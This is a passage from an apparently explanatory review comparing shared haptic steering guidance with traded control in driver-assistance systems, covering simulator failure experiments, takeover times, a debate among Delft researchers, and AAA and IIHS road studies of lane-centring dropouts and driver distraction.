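A much smaller and older experiment has had more influence. In *Cooperative Control and Active Interfaces for Vehicle Assistance and Automation* (Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues, 2008), ten people aged 18 to 59 drove a moving simulator at the German Aerospace Center along a winding road with a 50 km/h limit. They steered with a sidestick, a small motorized lever, instead of a wheel.

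In one mode the automation did everything and drivers could take their hands off the stick. In another, the automation did most of the driving by applying strong forces to the stick, but the driver had to add a little force in bends and to accelerate. Flemisch and colleagues describe an early lane-keeping system that worked on the same principle. The automation supplied about 80% of the steering force and the driver 20%, close to the split in the Toyota log described earlier.

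At the end of the last drive, the automation failed in a bend. All five drivers who had been supervising left the road, while all five who had been sharing the steering recovered, though some strayed briefly into the opposite lane. If the two groups had been equally able to recover, a split this complete would occur by chance about once in 126 times. So sharing the steering probably did help in that simulator, despite the small groups, but Flemisch and colleagues call the data preliminary and advise caution in using them.

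De Winter and colleagues, who reprint the drivers' paths from this experiment in their 2022 debate, present the failure as silent, but Flemisch and colleagues write that an acoustic signal announced it. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about silent failures. Its result is worse news for supervising drivers than the later account suggests, since all of them left the road despite a warning.

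The supervising drivers were slow because they had been free to do something else, so they had to find the stick and work out the bend at the same moment. In the earlier drives, people could also search for symbols on a screen to their lower right, and they completed an average of 35.2 searches under full automation, compared with 6.6 when they drove by hand.

### A faulty accelerator

Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, tested a silent failure in the control of speed. Phantom traffic jams form without an outside cause, when small changes in drivers' speed grow as they pass back along a dense line of cars. Twenty-four people steered round a simulated ring road with 20 other cars, at speeds up to about 20 km/h. In one drive they worked the pedals themselves, in another the automation worked them, and in a third they used a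 haptic accelerator, which grew stiffer or softer to nudge them towards a speed that would break up the jam.

After eight minutes of each assisted drive, the software received a distance of 1,000 m to the car in front, as if the camera had lost sight of it. Under full automation the car sped up, and five of the 24 drivers hit the car ahead. No one did when using the haptic pedal, and the smallest gap after the failure was significantly larger than under full automation. The difference in collisions just missed statistical significance (p = 0.074), which is unsurprising with so few collisions.

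The haptic pedal's design also made this fault mild. Koerten and colleagues had set the pedal to stiffen ten times as strongly when the driver should slow down as it softened when the driver should speed up, because people in pilot tests did not notice the feedback when the two settings were equal. The fault prompted drivers to speed up, so the pedal softened only weakly, and the car still accelerated only as far as the driver pressed. If the pedal had softened more, more drivers might have accelerated towards the car in front.

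When the automation worked, the ranking was reversed. Full automation, the mode in which the collisions happened, cleared the jam in all 24 drives, compared with 22 with the haptic pedal and 15 when drivers had no help.

### Sharing that starts after the warning

Shared control can also begin once a supervising driver has taken over. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested this with 30 people, who played a game on a touchscreen while the simulated car drove itself at 100 km/h. A beep and a flashing icon then signalled them to steer round a stationary vehicle. In one drive the automation stopped steering completely when they intervened, while in the other it became weaker but kept guiding the wheel through the lane change. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and de Vries (2021) later published a comparison of the same two approaches in *SAE Level-3 Automation*.

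Drivers reacted equally fast in both drives, as expected, since the drives were identical until the driver reacted. With the guidance still on, they followed a steadier path but passed closer to the stationary vehicle. Drivers with only five seconds' notice took about two seconds to act, leaving about three for a lane change that the guidance always planned to last four.

Five takeovers ended in a collision, four of them under traded control. In all five, the driver failed to react to the warning in time, so the guidance could not have made a difference and the higher count under traded control is not evidence for sharing. Because the failures were announced and every driver began as a supervisor, van Dintel provides evidence about the handover of steering but very little about whether sharing control beforehand keeps a driver ready.

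### Why the shutdown experiments point the other way

None of this contradicts the Delft result that drivers who lose strong guidance do worse than drivers who never had it. The shutdown experiments compare a driver who shares control with one who steers unaided, while George, Flemisch and Koerten compare a driver who shares control with one who supervises the automation.

The earlier drift calculation shows why a driver who shares control does worse than an unaided driver, who has no assistance to lose, but better than one who has handed over the steering. In the 750 m bend at 100 km/h, if nobody corrects the steering after the guidance stops, the car reaches the line in about 1.9 seconds when the driver was supplying half the steering and in about 1.3 seconds when the driver was supplying none. The driver who was supplying none may also have to find the wheel before correcting.

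Of these experiments, only Mulder and Abbink's covers all three situations. The collision rates reported earlier follow the same order: lowest without help, higher with faulty guidance and highest with faulty automation. The last rate is for automation that nobody corrects, so it is an upper limit on the collision rate with a supervising driver, not a measurement of it.

Whether haptic guidance makes a failure more or less dangerous therefore depends on what the driver would otherwise be doing. Strong guidance adds a risk for someone who would have steered unaided, but sharing control probably gives someone who would have used a hands-off system a larger safety margin. Shared control can also come close to hands-off driving, since the drivers who almost let go of the wheel under double-gain guidance had little more to do than someone supervising a hands-off system.

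### The debate between the experimenters

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter ran the shutdown experiment together but disagree about what to conclude from this research. They held classroom debates on it for about ten years before publishing the arguments in 2022, each signing his own part.

De Winter opens with six known problems of automation. People lose track of the traffic or of what the system is doing, lose their skills, and swing between boredom and overload. They also change their behaviour in ways that offset the safety benefit, rely on the system too much, or refuse to use it. Abbink accepts the list but attributes the problems to traded control, which asks people to supervise. In his view, the same automation would cause fewer of them if drivers felt it as torque on the steering wheel.

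He argues that drivers must be able to step in at any time because they remain legally responsible. A driver with hands on the wheel feels what the automation is about to do and can correct it without switching it off. These small corrections teach the driver where the system is weak, and the arms can respond by reflex when it goes wrong. In his view, trading control works in airliners because airlines select and train pilots and put two of them in the cockpit, and because pilots usually have far more time to respond than drivers do.

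Abbink limits the argument for shared control to the period in which the driver still has to catch the automation's errors. Once manufacturers take responsibility for what the car does while the automation is on, he thinks traded control is the better choice.

De Winter replies that the benefits are too small to justify keeping a person in the loop. On the Delft road, continuous guidance kept drivers only 7 to 9 cm closer to the lane centre on average. In car-following, one experiment found that a haptic accelerator made people slightly less steady. Machines also already do both tasks better than people, so if accuracy were the aim, it would be simplest to let the machine steer.

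He argues that shared control has many of the same problems. Drivers go faster with it, and they may lose skills if the guidance hypothesis is right. He thinks the long-term effect could be worse than under traded control because people would keep moving between cars whose steering feels different. He calls the opposite view speculative, but he has no long-term data for his own either.

His other main objection is that the driver and the automation can conflict. If the automation steers to overtake while the driver means to stay in lane, they push against each other, and no software can predict a driver's intentions perfectly. In a survey he cites, drivers trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because the lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable. Drivers who switch it off for that reason get no benefit from it. He adds that the guidance torque is sometimes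 too weak to feel, as when the car is already well centred, so a driver cannot always tell by touch whether the system is on. The shutdown experiment supports this, because most drivers did not notice that the bandwidth guidance had stopped.

As for the five drivers who left the road, de Winter asks how often a complete failure would happen at the worst possible moment to a driver who did not know the system's limits. He prefers to count all the collisions, including those that the automation prevents. For this he uses a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020), in which a car had to swerve round a pedestrian. The expected number of collisions in 1,000 such emergencies is

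$$N = 1000\,[\,r\,c + (1-r)\,f\,]$$

where r is the share of emergencies in which the automation steers the right way, c is the chance of a collision when it does, and f is the chance when it steers into oncoming traffic. Full automation in the experiment always avoided the pedestrian when it was right and always crashed when it was wrong, so c is 0 and f is 1. With r at 99%, it has 10 collisions. De Winter's figures for shared control are 55 with strong guidance and 228 with weak guidance.

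Only 10 of the 1,000 emergencies involve a fault, so faults can explain at most 10 of the collisions under shared control. In at least 45 of the 55 collisions, and at least 218 of the 228, the guidance was steering the right way and the driver did not let it finish or did not add enough steering. De Winter calculates that even if the automation were wrong in a quarter of emergencies, it would still cause fewer collisions than shared control.

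The arithmetic is correct but applies to a different task. An emergency swerve is over before a person can contribute much, whereas a driver in a long bend has time to notice an error and correct it. In that experiment, traded control also disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not interfere. De Winter mentions a related study in which people were often unwilling to let go of the wheel, which would be a problem in a car with an ordinary steering column. Abbink had excluded emergency systems from the debate because they act only at the last moment and drivers do not expect emergency braking to drive for them. De Winter objects that this removes the best example of traded control to win the argument.

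Petermeijer finds both of them selective. He considers it plausible that physical contact keeps a driver's attention on the road, but he sees little evidence for it, and he thinks drivers might stop paying attention after prolonged use even with their hands on the wheel. He also objects to de Winter's statistic that human error causes nearly all accidents. The driver is legally in control of the car and so gets the blame as long as the car works as designed, and the figure doesn't show how automation would perform in the same situations.

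Petermeijer bases the choice between shared and traded control on the complexity of the surroundings, which determines how much notice the automation can give. On a motorway it can often detect its limits in advance and ask the driver to take over early, so traded control works well. His example is a Mercedes-Benz system, then recently approved, which worked only on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver ten seconds to take over. On busier roads the limits are harder to foresee and drivers may have to correct the automation at any moment, so he recommends shared control, or traded control with the hands kept near the wheel. In dense city traffic he expects even shared guidance to hinder drivers more than help them, so he thinks the driver should steer alone.

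This is less conclusive than it seems, because Petermeijer drew the curves behind it as a hypothesis and nobody had measured them. The underlying disagreement is about how quickly automation will improve. De Winter expects it to handle most roads soon, while Abbink expects progress to be slow. Petermeijer thinks better technology will let traded control spread to harder roads, but he warns, citing research on automation in general, that the better a system performs in routine use, the worse the consequences when it fails. The double-gain guidance in the shutdown experiment fits that pattern.

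## Takeover time and the gradual return of steering to the driver

The average driver takes over in less than three seconds, well within the ten seconds' notice in Petermeijer's motorway example. But takeover time ends when the driver starts to steer, and many drivers steer unevenly for several seconds after that. Several research groups have therefore tried leaving some of the guidance on during those seconds.

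### Hands on the wheel before the steering settles

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from a car that has been driving itself. They measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input, usually when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal passes 10% of its range. Other researchers measure only until the driver's hands are back on the wheel.

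The review's average of 2.72 seconds comes from Zhang and colleagues (2019), who pooled 129 studies. The individual studies' averages range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate a much shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers. Most drivers take over relatively quickly but a minority take far longer, so a warning timed for the average driver comes too late for many others.

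Drivers put their hands back on the wheel well before they have the car under control. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, the warning came once the car had strayed 1.5 m. Drivers with no other task had their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds but needed about 4.2 seconds to reach a safe position. Drivers who had been reading, watching a video or answering questions took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds to grasp the wheel and needed at least half a second longer to reach a safe position.

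Steering takes even longer to settle. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 704 takeovers in a moving simulator, where the car warned drivers five seconds before its automation became unavailable. Drivers were looking at the road again within about two seconds of taking over, but the variation in their steering-wheel angle levelled off only after about eight seconds, and their speed after eight to ten.

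Part of that variation was necessary steering, because these drivers took over to change lanes, park or deal with a pedestrian crossing. Gruden and colleagues also compared each moment with later moments in the same takeover, not with ordinary manual driving. Their figure of eight seconds is therefore rough, and other methods give longer times. They cite three experiments in which drivers said "stable" when they felt in control, on average after 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, cite an experiment in which drivers steered worse for 20 seconds after an automation failure than manual drivers did after a gust of wind.

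Sekadakis and Yannis, in *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, pooled 51 studies and found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and more variation in lane position. Drivers may steer badly because they rush, or dangerous situations may make them both respond faster and drive more roughly. Either way, a designer who picks the warning with the shortest takeover time might end up with the worst steering.

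Drivers under haptic guidance already have their hands on the wheel, so hands-on-wheel time is almost useless as a measure of takeover. The important measures are how soon the driver replaces the missing torque and how evenly they apply it.

### How much notice a warning gives

Drivers who get more notice use some of the extra time before taking over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers took over after an average of 2.10 seconds with five seconds' notice and 2.89 seconds with seven. Researchers in their sample recommend 5 to 15 seconds of notice, depending on the speed and the task. From those recommendations, Liang and colleagues calculate that a driver needs about six seconds after taking over, on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. If the request comes too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm.

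Some cars give the driver almost no warning time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports tests of two real cars that reached the limits of their lane keeping and began to leave the lane. One warned the driver 0.56 seconds before the car would cross the line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waited for the warning and then took the average 2.72 seconds to take over would have been over the line for more than two seconds.

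Drivers do better when they can see from the road that a failure is likely. Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, had 36 people supervise a simulated car with lane keeping and adaptive cruise control while doing a touchscreen task. In the predictable failure, the car followed the edge line into a right-turn lane at an intersection. Drivers had learned beforehand that it might do this, and a sign announced the intersection. In the unpredictable failure, the car veered right on a straight road for no visible reason. Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when the failure was predictable.

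Hopkins also compared a warning six seconds before the failure with a display that showed the automation's reliability throughout the drive. Both helped, and at predictable failures drivers appeared to take over sooner and steer better with the display than with the warning. However, the displayed reliability began to fall at least 26 seconds before a failure, and every fall ended in one, so the display served as an earlier and perfectly accurate warning. Hopkins acknowledges that the comparison was unfair. The result for predictable failures also comes from a single intersection, because Hopkins excluded the second one, where participants could not foresee the failure.

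### What a fade buys in a bend

The earlier drift formula assumes that the missing share of the steering disappears at once. If the guidance fades evenly to zero over T seconds and the driver does nothing, the car's drift after t seconds, up to the end of the fade, is

$$d = s \times \frac{v^2 t^3}{6RT}$$

In the 750 m bend at 100 km/h, with the guidance supplying half the steering, the car reaches the line 1.9 seconds after the guidance suddenly stops. Fading the guidance out over two seconds extends this to 2.8 seconds, and fading it out over five seconds extends it to 3.7. A driver with the average takeover time would take over too late after the sudden stop but would have a second to spare with the five-second fade.

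The fade also makes the failure harder to notice. After one second, the car has drifted 26 cm if the guidance stopped suddenly, but only 2 cm if it is fading over five seconds. The line that Mole and colleagues fitted to silent failures suggests that drivers would respond after about 0.9 seconds to a sudden stop and 2.1 seconds to the fade. This delay would use up about 1.2 of the 1.8 seconds that the fade adds. A fade with a clear warning should therefore help more than a silent one.

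### Steadier paths after a handover

The experiments below begin with the car driving itself while the driver does something else. They test what happens when some assistance continues after the handover, and few of them reduce that assistance gradually.

In van Dintel's Delft experiment, the continued guidance dropped in one step to a weaker level as soon as the driver pushed on the wheel or braked. It stayed there until the driver switched it off or gave control back to the car. Each of the 30 drivers did ten takeovers with this guidance and ten in which the guidance ended completely, with either five or seven seconds' notice.

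Continued guidance made the swerve gentler and the path steadier at both levels of urgency. Van Dintel measured steadiness against each driver's own average path, so drivers were more consistent but not necessarily closer to the lane centre.

Response times were about the same with and without continued guidance. When drivers had five seconds' notice, they took an average of 1.98 seconds to respond with guidance and 2.07 seconds without it. When they had seven seconds' notice, they averaged 2.69 seconds with guidance and 2.55 seconds without it.

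Conflict torque was significantly higher with five seconds' notice than with seven, because drivers with less time wanted a sharper lane change than the guidance's fixed four-second one. They also made more steering corrections with guidance than without it when they had five seconds, but fewer when they had seven. A logging error weakens the comparison between the two urgency levels, because the warning came two seconds late in 45 of the 150 less urgent takeovers without continued guidance, and van Dintel had to count them as urgent.

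Kondo, Wada and Sonoda tested a true fade, in which the guidance weakened linearly once the driver began to steer. According to van Dintel, the car held a steadier position with the fade than when the automation switched off at the moment of the warning, but not a significantly steadier one than when the automation kept steering until the driver acted and then stopped. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the automation on until the driver steers, which is simpler to build than a fade.

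### Help in an emergency

Morales-Alvarez and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested only urgent takeovers. Twenty-three people sat in a simulated car that drove itself at 80 km/h until a pile of boxes fell onto the road 100 m ahead, about 4.5 seconds away. The car sounded a warning, and in half the drives a spring-like torque also pulled the wheel towards a path round the boxes. Before the warning, drivers either did nothing or did one of three tasks: naming the ink colours of printed words aloud, taking screws out of a bag, or typing a text backwards on a phone.

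| Activity before the warning | Collisions without guidance (of 23) | Collisions with guidance (of 23) | Lateral error without guidance (m) | Lateral error with guidance (m) | Response without guidance (s) | Response with guidance (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 9 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Naming colours | 20 | 6 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 1.36 | 1.09 |
| Finding screws | 18 | 9 | 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
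| Typing backwards | 15 | 4 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.23 | 1.37 |

Lateral error is the distance from an ideal lane-change path. The guidance significantly reduced both collisions and lateral error for distracted drivers, but not for undistracted drivers. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues explain that undistracted drivers started to steer sooner and overrode the guidance, whereas distracted drivers let it work for longer. The researchers did not report conflict torque, but drivers who override the guidance are pushing against the motor.

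The response times are hard to interpret because the clock stopped when the wheel had turned 2 degrees, and the motor could turn it that far before the driver did anything. The motor may therefore have caused the only significant change, the faster response after naming colours. Even if it did, a driver who is slow to look up benefits when the car has already begun to swerve.

In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) had 32 people follow another car through a misty town. After the warning, either the driver had full control or the software averaged the driver's steering and pedal commands with its own in a fixed, equal split. Because the mixing happened in software, drivers did not feel the software's share as a torque. The results did not include conflict torque or lane keeping.

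The car ahead braked hard one second after the warning in the ordinary version and at the same moment as the warning in the urgent version. Shared control lengthened the shortest time to collision in both (p = 0.024 and p = 0.044), although drivers generally braked later with it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that drivers put off braking because the car was helping. Shared control also made drivers more alike in the ordinary version, but it made them differ more in the urgent version, where several drivers crashed.

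Of the 32 drivers, 26 kept a clearly longer time to collision in the urgent version with sharing than without it, five were about the same and one did clearly worse. That driver braked 0.8 seconds sooner than without sharing but too weakly, and reported a much higher workload. A driver who controls only half the braking has to press harder than usual to stop in the same distance, and an emergency leaves no time to learn this. Haptic guidance has an advantage here because the driver can feel what the automation is doing.

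### Who asked for the handover

In *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving*, Maggi, Romano and Carsten (2020) at Leeds removed the time pressure. Sixteen people supervised a simulated car at 70 mph while searching for arrows on a laptop. In some trials the car asked them to take over, and in others they took over on their own after a set number of searches. For the next 2, 7 or 15 seconds they had strong lane keeping, a weaker lane departure assist or no help. They then had to change lanes, sometimes with another car in the blind spot.

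Drivers requested control about 5.0 seconds after the car prompted them to, and 9.5 seconds after finishing the searches when they could choose the moment themselves. While strong lane-keeping assistance continued, drivers who chose the moment applied 46% more torque than those who were prompted. With weak assistance or none, the two groups applied about the same torque. The extra torque suggests a conflict between driver and motor, because people who have decided to steer have a path in mind and the motor interferes with it.

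After requests from the car, drivers resisted less and tended to look at the road ahead less. When strong lane keeping then ended with no other assistance to replace it, half of the participants wandered more in their lane. Maggi and colleagues think these drivers believed the car was still in charge, although all of them had rated themselves as having most of the control. Drivers did better when lighter assistance followed, which favours returning steering to the driver gradually.

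Drivers also crashed less often when they had more time before the lane change. Those who had 15 seconds crashed half as often as those who had two, and about a third less often than those who had seven. This comparison combines all the forms of help, including none, so it reflects the effect of time more than that of guidance. The absolute crash rates mean little, because the simulator's single screen meant drivers could detect the car beside them only through the steering wheel, and some handovers had no blind-spot torque.

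Maggi (2022), in *Safe and seamless transfer of control authority*, adds a second simulator experiment and more specific timings. When the car asks the driver to take over, strong assistance helps most in the first five seconds, and drivers need about ten seconds before they can cope with a lane change. When the driver takes over unprompted, Maggi advises against assistance because it causes conflict with the driver and makes the drive less comfortable. Maggi also tried switching the assistance on and off to create a little conflict and make the driver more alert. This may have helped drivers resume steering sooner when the car had asked them to take over, but it had little effect when they had chosen to.

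None of these handovers was urgent, so the Leeds work does not show how a driver would react to strong guidance with an obstacle ahead. The Delft results suggest more conflict.

### When there is nothing left to fade

Steering assistance can fade out gradually only if the camera can still detect the road, the computer can still determine the path and the motor can still turn the wheel. If any of them stops suddenly, the torque disappears as it did in the shutdown experiments, unless backup hardware takes over. Zhou and colleagues make the same assumption when they apply their equal split only where the automation has not stopped completely.

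The assistance in these experiments was better than it might be in a real failure. Zhou and colleagues describe the ordinary version as a sensor failure, but the software's half of the control came from recordings of an experienced driver, which a broken sensor could not affect. In the experiment by Morales-Alvarez and colleagues, the guidance pulled drivers round the boxes, but a car that can steer round an obstacle has little need for the driver to take over. If the car had failed to detect the boxes, the same motor would have kept it on course towards them.

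Fading works less well when the guidance is wrong than when it is lost. In the earlier example, the driver had to apply 5 N·m against a mistaken controller, but only 3 N·m if it stopped. If the controller responds to the driver's push by fading over five seconds, the driver still needs 4 N·m halfway through. But a sudden release also causes errors, as it did for the Delft drivers who had been pushing against the guidance when it stopped.

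Fading the guidance therefore suits failures that a car can foresee or keep steering through, such as lane markings that are about to run out or a camera that is slowly losing its view. Hopkins could warn drivers six seconds before the car veered off a straight road only because the simulation had scheduled the failure. A real car that knew about a fault six seconds ahead could use the time to warn the driver and fade the guidance, but without that knowledge it could do neither.

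## Evidence from test tracks and cars on the road

Researchers can rarely study a sudden failure in a real vehicle, because cutting the guidance at motorway speed without warning the driver could kill someone. Most of the evidence from test tracks and roads instead covers how well guidance works outside a simulator, how often it drops out, and where drivers have their hands and eyes when it does.

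### Three kinds of guidance in a real truck

Roozendaal and colleagues compared continuous guidance and two versions of bandwidth guidance on the Volvo truck described earlier. Fifteen Volvo employees with truck licences drove a 6.3 km oval near Gothenburg at 85 km/h, with adaptive cruise control holding the speed. Each drove with all three types of guidance and with none. On one lap they only drove, and on another they also repeatedly looked for the largest circle on a tablet to the right of the wheel. In the assisted drives, they crossed the lane markings on purpose during an extra lap to feel how the system responded.

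The table gives the results. The lane departures are totals for all 15 drivers, calculated from the published averages.

| | No guidance | Bandwidth, stops below 0.4 m | Bandwidth, stops below 0.15 m | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures, driving only | 22 | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Lane departures, with tablet task | 46 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| Average distance from lane centre, driving only (m) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
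| Average distance from lane centre, with tablet task (m) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | – | −0.13 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

All three kinds of guidance cut distracted drivers' lane departures by about two thirds, but none reduced undistracted drivers' departures significantly. Drivers gave about as many correct answers on the tablet with guidance as without it, so they do not seem to have paid more attention to the tablet when they had guidance.

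Continuous guidance kept drivers closer to the lane centre than bandwidth guidance did in the Delft simulator, but not in the truck. Roozendaal and colleagues suggest that a truck's small margin within its lane leaves little room for improvement, and that small differences between designs are harder to detect on a real track. If the two types protect distracted drivers equally well, bandwidth guidance is easier to justify, because drivers' performance drops less when it fails.

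The researchers had expected continuous guidance to be less popular, but eight of the 15 drivers ranked it first. The bandwidth version that stopped below 0.4 m scored worst, possibly because its sudden pulses felt like false alarms. Seven drivers disliked where the continuous guidance placed the truck. They tended to drive about 20 cm right of the lane centre, and the guidance kept pulling them back. Roozendaal and colleagues think this could lead drivers to switch it off on longer journeys.

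In the thesis behind the study, *Design and real-world evaluation of lane-keeping support for truck drivers*, Roozendaal (2017) reports that all three designs were less effective and less popular in curves. The later paper averages the track's one measured curve with its two straights, which hides this weakness.

The study did not test a guidance failure. The experimenter switched the guidance off once per lap, at about the end of the second straight, but data logging stopped at the same point. Roozendaal and colleagues leave aftereffects and long-term reliance to future research, and note that their drives were very short compared with a truck driver's working day.

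### How often production systems drop out

For the *ADA Traffic Jam Evaluation* (2025), staff of the American motoring organisation AAA drove five 2024 models for 2,749 km on busy motorways around Los Angeles. They recorded each time the assistance switched off or, in their judgement, handled the situation badly. Three of the cars (a Honda, a Mazda and a Volkswagen) require the driver to hold the wheel, while a Ford and a Lexus allow hands-free driving on approved roads.

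| Average distance between events (km) | Hands-on cars | Hands-free cars |
|---|---|---|
| Poor lane centring | 14 | 37 |
| Poor lane centring that made the driver intervene | 18 | 55 |
| Lane centring, speed control or both switched off | 35 | 111 |
| Request to put hands back on the wheel | – | 9 |

The Delft experimenters cut the guidance once in every 12 km drive. That rate seems realistic, because in traffic AAA's hands-on cars steered badly about as often, and their assistance switched off about once every 35 km. Strong guidance leaves drivers with more margin overall only if failures are rare, and they were not rare in this traffic.

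Most of these failures were probably less dangerous than the simulated ones. The cars averaged 34 km/h. At that speed, a driver who loses half the steering in a 750 m bend has about 5.5 seconds before reaching the line, compared with 1.9 seconds at 100 km/h. The count of switch-offs also includes cases where only the speed control stopped.

An earlier test, AAA's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2020), covered faster roads, including the motorways between Los Angeles and San Francisco. Over about 6,400 km in five cars, staff recorded 173 lane departures, or one every 37 km, and 206 cases of erratic positioning, such as swinging from side to side in the lane. In most of another 135 events, the system switched off or would not switch on. The two tests used different cars, roads and categories, so they do not show whether the technology improved between them.

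Some of the failures happened in curves, where they do the most harm. All the drivers of the Subaru Outback found that its steering assistance could not reliably handle moderate curves. The assistance either switched off on the way into the curve, or let the car leave the lane and then switched off. It often stopped steering just as it warned that the car was leaving the lane. AAA infers that the system could detect the curved lane markings but had reached the limit of how far it could turn the wheel. If so, the assistance stopped when the bend required the most torque.

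Drivers could also fail to notice when the assistance stopped. In the Kia Telluride, the icons that showed this were easy to overlook, and the system sometimes went about two minutes without prompting the driver to steer. AAA's 2025 test also found that drivers could miss the icons and sounds, particularly when they were looking at the road. Even when a car signals a failure, then, the driver can be little better off than if it had given no signal.

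Hands-free cars had fewer faults per kilometre, but this doesn't show that driving hands-free is safer. These systems work only on roads the manufacturer has mapped, and they hand back the steering when conditions get difficult, which happened every 9 km in AAA's test. Their drivers also have to find the wheel when the steering stops. In the 2020 test, the Cadillac with the hands-free Super Cruise system had far fewer lane-keeping problems than the other cars, but sudden switch-offs with little or no warning worried its drivers. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer studied how 14 drivers' attention and control of the car changed when such a system switched itself off on real roads. Their results apply more to drivers who supervise the system than to those who share the steering with it.

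AAA's counts do not measure what ordinary drivers do after the assistance drops out. The drivers were staff who were looking for faults and knew they had to be ready to intervene. Nobody drove the same routes without assistance for comparison, and the published results do not include how far the cars strayed after the assistance stopped.

### Attention and grip over several weeks

Ordinary drivers may not keep their eyes on the road or their hands on the wheel. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) filmed 29 people in the Boston area who each used a Volvo S90 as their own car for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. Volvo intended drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, and the car warns them if it detects no steering torque for a while. Pilot Assist is therefore much closer to continuous haptic guidance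 than a hands-free system is.

Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study, so the researchers analysed three groups separately. The table compares the first two weeks with the last two, for driving above 25 mph on motorways and similar roads. "Distracted" means using a phone or the car's controls, eating, grooming, reading or doing something similar.

| | Before the updates (10 drivers) | Between the updates (10 drivers) | After both updates (9 drivers) |
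|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with Pilot Assist | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist (%) | 5.7, then 18.8 | 7.4, then 24.7 | 31.8, then 33.7 |
| Time distracted in manual driving (%) | 12.1, then 16.8 | 12.8, then 9.6 | 15.2, then 18.7 |
| Time with both hands off the wheel, with Pilot Assist (%) | 0.5, then 6.2 | 0.1, then 0.0 | 1.5, then 2.0 |

The first two groups were initially less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but by the end they were more distracted with it. The third group was distracted about a third of the time with Pilot Assist from the start, roughly twice as much as when driving manually.

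Drivers in the third group had at least one hand on the wheel 98% of the time, but were still distracted for a third of it. These figures support Petermeijer's suspicion that holding the wheel does not keep people attentive in the long run. Volvo says the updates also let drivers steer more before the lane centring became inactive, a step towards shared control, but the third group was the most distracted.

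The updates may not explain that, because the third group's training emphasised the benefits of the system, while the other groups heard more about its limits. The third group also drove more than twice as far on these roads as either of the others. People chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, so they may have used it mostly in easy traffic, when they would have felt freer to pick up a phone anyway.

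The figures for hands off the wheel come from very little driving. For the first group's last two weeks, the figure is 6.2% of one hour, or less than four minutes. According to a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), based on an earlier analysis of this group, drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they were at the beginning. In the later analysis, the odds with Pilot Assist were 9.6 times as high as in the first two weeks and 17.4 times as high as in manual driving during the same final weeks. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.4 figure runs from 3.4 to 88, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

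Reagan's team also recorded whether drivers touched the wheel, but not how much torque they applied. A driver resting a finger on the rim and one supplying half the steering torque would look the same in the data, although they would have to add very different amounts after a failure.

Some of the rise in distraction may come from getting used to the car. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, a study of systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises, found that people used their phones more each week, whether or not the automation was on. AAA cites a 12-month study of 50 people driving their own cars, who looked away from the road more often and for longer when the assistance was on. These owners already knew their cars, so novelty is a less likely explanation, but they too chose when to use the system.

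Steering torque can also give the car a false reading of the driver's attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes another month-long study, in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla with Autopilot. According to The Star's *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech* (2024), they covered about 19,300 km and set off 3,858 attention warnings, or one every 5 km. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel.

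Nudging the wheel resets the warning, but a driver can do it without watching the road. Tesla drivers interviewed for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* said they kept a hand on the wheel mainly to satisfy the torque sensor. Some worried that the weight of two hands could accidentally switch the system off. Autopilot stops steering when the driver steers, so drivers have a reason to apply as little torque as possible.

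Systems that keep helping while the driver steers may encourage better habits. In the survey of 1,260 owners mentioned earlier, IIHS showed people videos of a car passing a large pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line. Owners of Ford and Nissan systems, which share the steering with the driver, were 40% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup had been weaving. The owners were responding to videos, not driving, and people who buy different makes may differ in other ways. The study's lead author acknowledges that there could be many reasons for the gap.

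### A crash in which the steering misled the driver

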